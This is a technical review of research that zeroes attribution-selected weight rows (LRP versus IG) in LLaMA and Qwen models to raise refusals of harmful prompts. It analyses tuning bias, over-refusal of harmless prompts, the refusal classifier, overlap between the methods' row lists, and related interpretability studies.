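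1. For each prompt x, compute a refusal margin. This is the average logit of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
2. Use LRP or IG to score each row's contribution R_i(x) to the margin. A negative score means that the row favours compliance, so average max(−R_i(x), 0), once over the harmful prompts and once over the harmless ones.
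3. Turn both averages into percentile ranks within each layer and subtract: C_i = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts.
4. Subtract a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary text: S_i = C_i − λ·L_i, where L_i is the row's percentile rank for predicting Wikipedia text. Then zero the share k of rows with the highest S_i.

With λ = 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95 on harmful prompts, 0.40 on harmless prompts and 0.60 on ordinary text scores 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. A row with ranks of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, which probably helps with any fluent answer, scores 0.02 − 0.49 = −0.47, so the method does not change it. For LRP on hate in LLaMA-3.1-8B with k = 2%, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised refusals from 70% to 81%.

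The researchers tried 36 combinations of λ and k for each model, method and topic. Among the combinations where the model refused at most 10% of harmless prompts and had a perplexity of at most 100, they reported the one with the most refusals of harmful test prompts. Choosing settings based on the same results that are reported makes those results look better than they are. This should help LRP and IG about equally, but random rows had no λ to tune, so there were fewer settings to choose from. The perplexity limit is also loose, since no unedited model scored above 25.

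### IG's lead disappears in the larger models

The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that each edited model refused, first with LRP and then with IG.

| Topic | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 75, 92 | 80, 94 | 82, 84 | 96, 91 |
| Crime | 69, 88 | 81, 98 | 91, 84 | 97, 91 |
| Adult | 41, 81 | 41, 77 | 49, 54 | 88, 95 |
| Medical | 59, 52 | 51, 72 | 74, 58 | 67, 66 |
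| Legal | 20, 46 | 33, 62 | 48, 54 | 50, 55 |

IG won nine of the ten comparisons on the two smallest models, by 14 to 39 percentage points. On the two larger models, each method won five. Eswar and colleagues call this a reversal and conclude that no method is best for every architecture.

Several of the later results don't clearly show which method is better. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence intervals overlap for hate, adult content and law, the three topics on which IG led. IG's lead on adult content also depended on a relaxed rule, because no IG setting met the limit on refusing harmless prompts and the researchers accepted one that refused 18% of them. On Qwen3-8B, the difference for medicine is two prompts out of 500. The results are therefore strong evidence that IG loses its large lead, but weaker evidence that LRP overtakes it.

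### Topics and the cost of refusing

The next table shows how the edits affected LLaMA-3.1-8B. The unedited model scored 68% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 51% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Topic and method | Rows zeroed | Harmless prompts refused | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, LRP | 2% | 0.4% | 13 | −8 | −22 |
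| Hate, IG | 0.5% | 1.6% | 13 | −6 | −27 |
| Crime, LRP | 2% | 0.8% | 13 | −8 | −32 |
| Crime, IG | 0.5% | 8.0% | 13 | −9 | −34 |
| Adult, LRP | 1% | 0.8% | 13 | −6 | −28 |
| Adult, IG | 0.5% | 18.0% | 13 | −15 | −45 |
| Medical, LRP | 10% | 2.8% | 40 | −45 | −51 |
| Medical, IG | 1% | 9.0% | 13 | −9 | −33 |
| Legal, LRP | 10% | 4.2% | 50 | −45 | −51 |
| Legal, IG | 1% | 9.6% | 13 | −19 | −45 |

With LRP, the edits for hate and crime zeroed 2% of the rows, while those for medicine and law zeroed 10% and left the model unable to solve any arithmetic problems. Eswar and colleagues' explanation is that few rows rank very differently on harmful and harmless prompts about medicine or law, so the edit has to include many weaker rows, and zeroing that many damages the model.

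This explanation doesn't fit IG, which got the same model to refuse more than half of the harmful medical and legal prompts with 1% of the rows. It also doesn't fit LLaMA-3.2-3B, where the chosen LRP edit zeroed 5% of the rows for hate and only 1% for law. The collapse seems to depend on the method and model as well as the topic.

LRP's wins also look weaker given how many rows it zeroed. To lead on medicine in LLaMA-3.1-8B, it zeroed ten times as many rows as IG. In its only win on the two small models, again on medicine, it zeroed 15% of the rows and raised perplexity to 99, just inside the limit, while IG zeroed 1% and reached 27. With a stricter perplexity limit, IG would probably have won both comparisons.

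Even the milder edits did damage that barely showed in perplexity. For hate and crime, the model's arithmetic score fell by 22 to 34 points from 51, while perplexity rose by only a few points.

### Whether layers explain the winner

Eswar and colleagues propose that the better method assigns relevance to the layers where a model computes refusal. As evidence, they report where each method located the 1% of rows with the strongest contrast for hate. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's were in the first third. In Qwen3-8B, both methods' rows were concentrated in the first third, LRP's more strongly, with 59%. They argue that rows in early layers have a larger effect because more layers amplify it, but that this effect also spreads to harmless prompts.

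Some of the results fit. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused more harmless prompts after the IG edits than after the LRP edits on all five topics. In Qwen3-8B, LRP chose earlier rows for hate, and the model refused 8.4% of harmless prompts after the LRP edit and 1.4% after the IG edit. But Eswar and colleagues say that LRP did better on both measures in Qwen3-8B, which isn't true for hate.

The layer counts are also a weak basis for a general explanation. They cover only hate, on which the two methods were almost tied in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and they exclude the small models, where the gaps were largest. They include rows with a strong contrast in either direction and omit the fluency penalty, so they don't describe the rows that the researchers zeroed. The main weakness is that the researchers didn't separately measure where each model computes refusal, so the explanation could be made to fit whichever method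 won.

Activation patching could supply that measurement. A researcher would copy one layer's activations from a harmless prompt into a harmful one, record the change in the refusal margin, and repeat this for every layer. They could then use the results to predict which method would work better for each model and topic. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) shows that such measurements are practical. It ranks layers by the effect of patching them in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and compares versions of each model with different post-training.

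A second test would swap the number of rows the two methods select in each layer. If IG selected 200 rows from a layer and LRP selected 50, the researcher would zero the 200 rows LRP ranks highest in that layer, and likewise in every other layer. If the choice of layers explains IG's lead in the small models, LRP should catch up.

IG may favour early layers in general. Across five models and six tasks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits from EAP-IG drew more on earlier layers than circuits from RelP, which uses LRP's rules. Even if this bias is the same in every model, the best method could differ between models that compute refusal at different depths.

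### Random rows in the same layers

For LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues ran a layer-matched control, with three random sets of rows per topic.

| Topic | LRP rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of layers alone clearly doesn't produce refusals, but the comparison with random edits may overstate the effect of the LRP edit. The unedited model already refused 49% of the hate prompts, and editing random rows lowered that rate. The LRP edit therefore raised refusals by about 33 points over the unedited model, compared with 54 over the random control. The random edits may also do badly because, unlike the LRP edit, they don't avoid rows that matter for ordinary text. In the base version of this model, zeroing a random 5% of rows raised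 perplexity to 101. The medical and legal controls zeroed 10%, so those models may have produced text too broken to count as a refusal. A fairer control would use random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as the LRP rows do.

Beating random rows also doesn't show that the chosen rows carry information about harm. On questions about capital cities, removing 12 neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions. The same check on refusal would replace each row's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless one.

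Ranking by average activation lowered refusals on hate from 49% to 12%, the opposite effect from LRP and IG. This ranking ignores whether a row favours refusal or compliance, and Eswar and colleagues think it removed some of the rows that the model uses to refuse.

### What counts as a refusal

The harmless prompts in the main test understated how often the edited models refuse safe requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused about 30% of them before the edits and between 57% and 88% after edits based on LRP, IG or their consensus. After the LRP edit for crime, Qwen3-8B refused 7.8% of the ordinary harmless prompts but nearly all of OR-Bench-Hard, up from 60%. At these settings, the models seem to have become more sensitive to alarming language without getting much better at recognising harm.

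The refusal rates also depend on a single small classifier that labels each response as a refusal or an answer. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that it responds to typical refusal phrases, and they chose which rows to edit by the rows' effect on the opening words of such phrases. The classifier might therefore count a response as a refusal if it began with "I must decline" and then gave the harmful instructions. They consider this unlikely because refusals also rose on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful questions. But the same classifier scored those responses, so the result shows that the edits work on new questions without ruling out this kind of error. A judge that checked whether the response contained harmful help would address the problem.

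### How two different lists can both work

For every model and topic, the top 1% of rows from LRP and the top 1% from IG had a Jaccard overlap (shared rows divided by all rows on either list) of 3–6%. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their rows, so these lists share 6–11%, not the 3–6 rows in every 100 that Eswar and colleagues describe. For hate in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the lists share about 1,500 of 13,800 rows. Two random lists would share 1%. Zeroing only the shared rows would show how much of the effect they account for.

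The method affected which rows were selected more than the topic did. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP selected for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, about ten times the overlap between LRP and IG on either topic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar pattern for attention heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

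Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many sets of rows are enough. Lists that barely overlap can succeed in at least three ways, which have different implications.

The rows' effects may simply add up. Suppose ten rows each add 1 to the model's leaning towards compliance, and compliance leads refusal by 4.5. Zeroing any five rows makes the model refuse, so two lists of five with no row in common both work, although no row acts as a backup for another. Yavuz's results suggest that this happens more easily when the lead is small. When altering all 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer, separate subsets could each change it on 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but on only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so this is only a first indication.

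The two lists may also contain different rows that feed the same neurons. Two rows feed each gated MLP neuron, and zeroing either one silences it. Such rows made up 78% of LRP's top 1% in LLaMA-3.1-8B. If LRP lists a neuron's gate row and IG lists the other row, the overlap is zero even though both edits silence the same neuron. Counting each pair of rows as one neuron would show how often this happens.

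A third possibility is that the lists are complementary because they contain successive parts of one process. An early row might help detect the type of request, and a late row might use that signal to begin a compliant answer. Zeroing either would stop the process. This is consistent with the results in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where IG's rows are earlier than LRP's.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, in the related case of circuits that preserve a behaviour, one set of connections can replace another without changing the answer under two conditions. The right answer's logit must always lead by at least γ, and the two sets' contributions to each logit must differ by less than γ/2 on every input. The swap can then lower the leading logit and raise a rival's by less than γ/2 each, so the right answer stays ahead. Both sets give faithful circuits, even if they have few connections in common.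 The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so it doesn't show that real models contain them.

Whichever explanation is right, more than one set of rows can produce refusals, so neither list should be called the mechanism of refusal.

### Other tasks and model families

Methods that score about the same on one task can score very differently on another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks attention heads and MLPs and compares the rankings by CPR, where higher is better. On four verb agreement tasks, input times gradient scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as IG. On each of four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14, while IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. Researchers who tested only verb agreement might have concluded that IG's path integral was not worth the extra computation.

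Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared scores across both tasks and models. They tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on answering questions about images, reading text in images, writing captions and matching captions to images. They ranked MLP neurons on 7,000 images, masked the top 1% and measured the relative drop in performance on another 3,000.

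Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads that matter most for the task. It then disables these heads one at a time and records how much each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer falls. The neurons whose contributions fall most receive the highest scores. The table gives the drop in performance as a percentage.

| Score | Questions, LLaVA | Questions, Qwen | Captions, LLaVA | Captions, Qwen |
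|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the neuron is active | 11.3 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| Average activation size | 6.8 | 22.1 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| HONES | 27.3 | 36.5 | 19.8 | 24.8 |
| Random neurons | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Which of the two activation scores did better depended on both the model and the task. On questions, activation frequency did better in LLaVA and activation size did better in Qwen, and the reverse was true on captions. For reading text, the published results for these scores are identical in both models, which is probably a copying error.

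The ranking was more consistent among scores that take the answer into account. On questions, HONES came first in both models, followed by a gradient-based score, a method that patches groups of neurons, the log-probability score of Yu and Ananiadou, and a direct readout of logits. This is only one task, and the random neurons came from the whole model rather than being matched by layer to those HONES selected. Still, the result suggests that rankings vary most when scores don't measure the neurons' effect on the output.

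The important layers also differed by task. The neurons HONES identified for matching captions to images were most common in the middle layers, while those for the other three tasks were more common in later layers. If LRP and IG tend to select neurons at different depths, as they did in LLaMA-3.1-8B, one might work better for matching captions and the other for writing them.

Even within one task, the important neurons vary from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes related work in which different wordings of one task led to systematically different circuits, and the differences depended on the model. A method's result can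 therefore depend on the prompts used to compute its scores.

### Further training moves the important parts

A ranking can also become outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They measured the effect of intervening on each connection between weight matrices and added up how much these effects changed during training. Because their units were whole matrices, the results don't show whether individual neurons changed roles.

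The circuits changed even when the model had answered every training example correctly before fine-tuning. Attention connections usually changed more than MLP connections, although the MLP connections changed more on a task about gendered pronouns. Some of the measured change may be noise, because on the tasks the model had already mastered, attention circuits computed with the same weights on two random subsets, each a fifth of the data, had a rank correlation of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

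This matters because engineers often locate the parts of a model responsible for a skill and then train only those parts. When Chen and colleagues did this for arithmetic, choosing parts by their importance before training worked about as well as choosing the same number at random. When they trained a model to forget facts about biology, the chosen parts did better, but only slightly, with 73.6% forgotten compared with 71.6% for random parts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater stability of MLPs, which they believe store most factual knowledge.

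Choosing parts by their importance after fine-tuning gave better results on arithmetic, which supports the idea that the earlier ranking had become outdated. This method isn't practical yet, because finding those parts required fine-tuning the whole model first.
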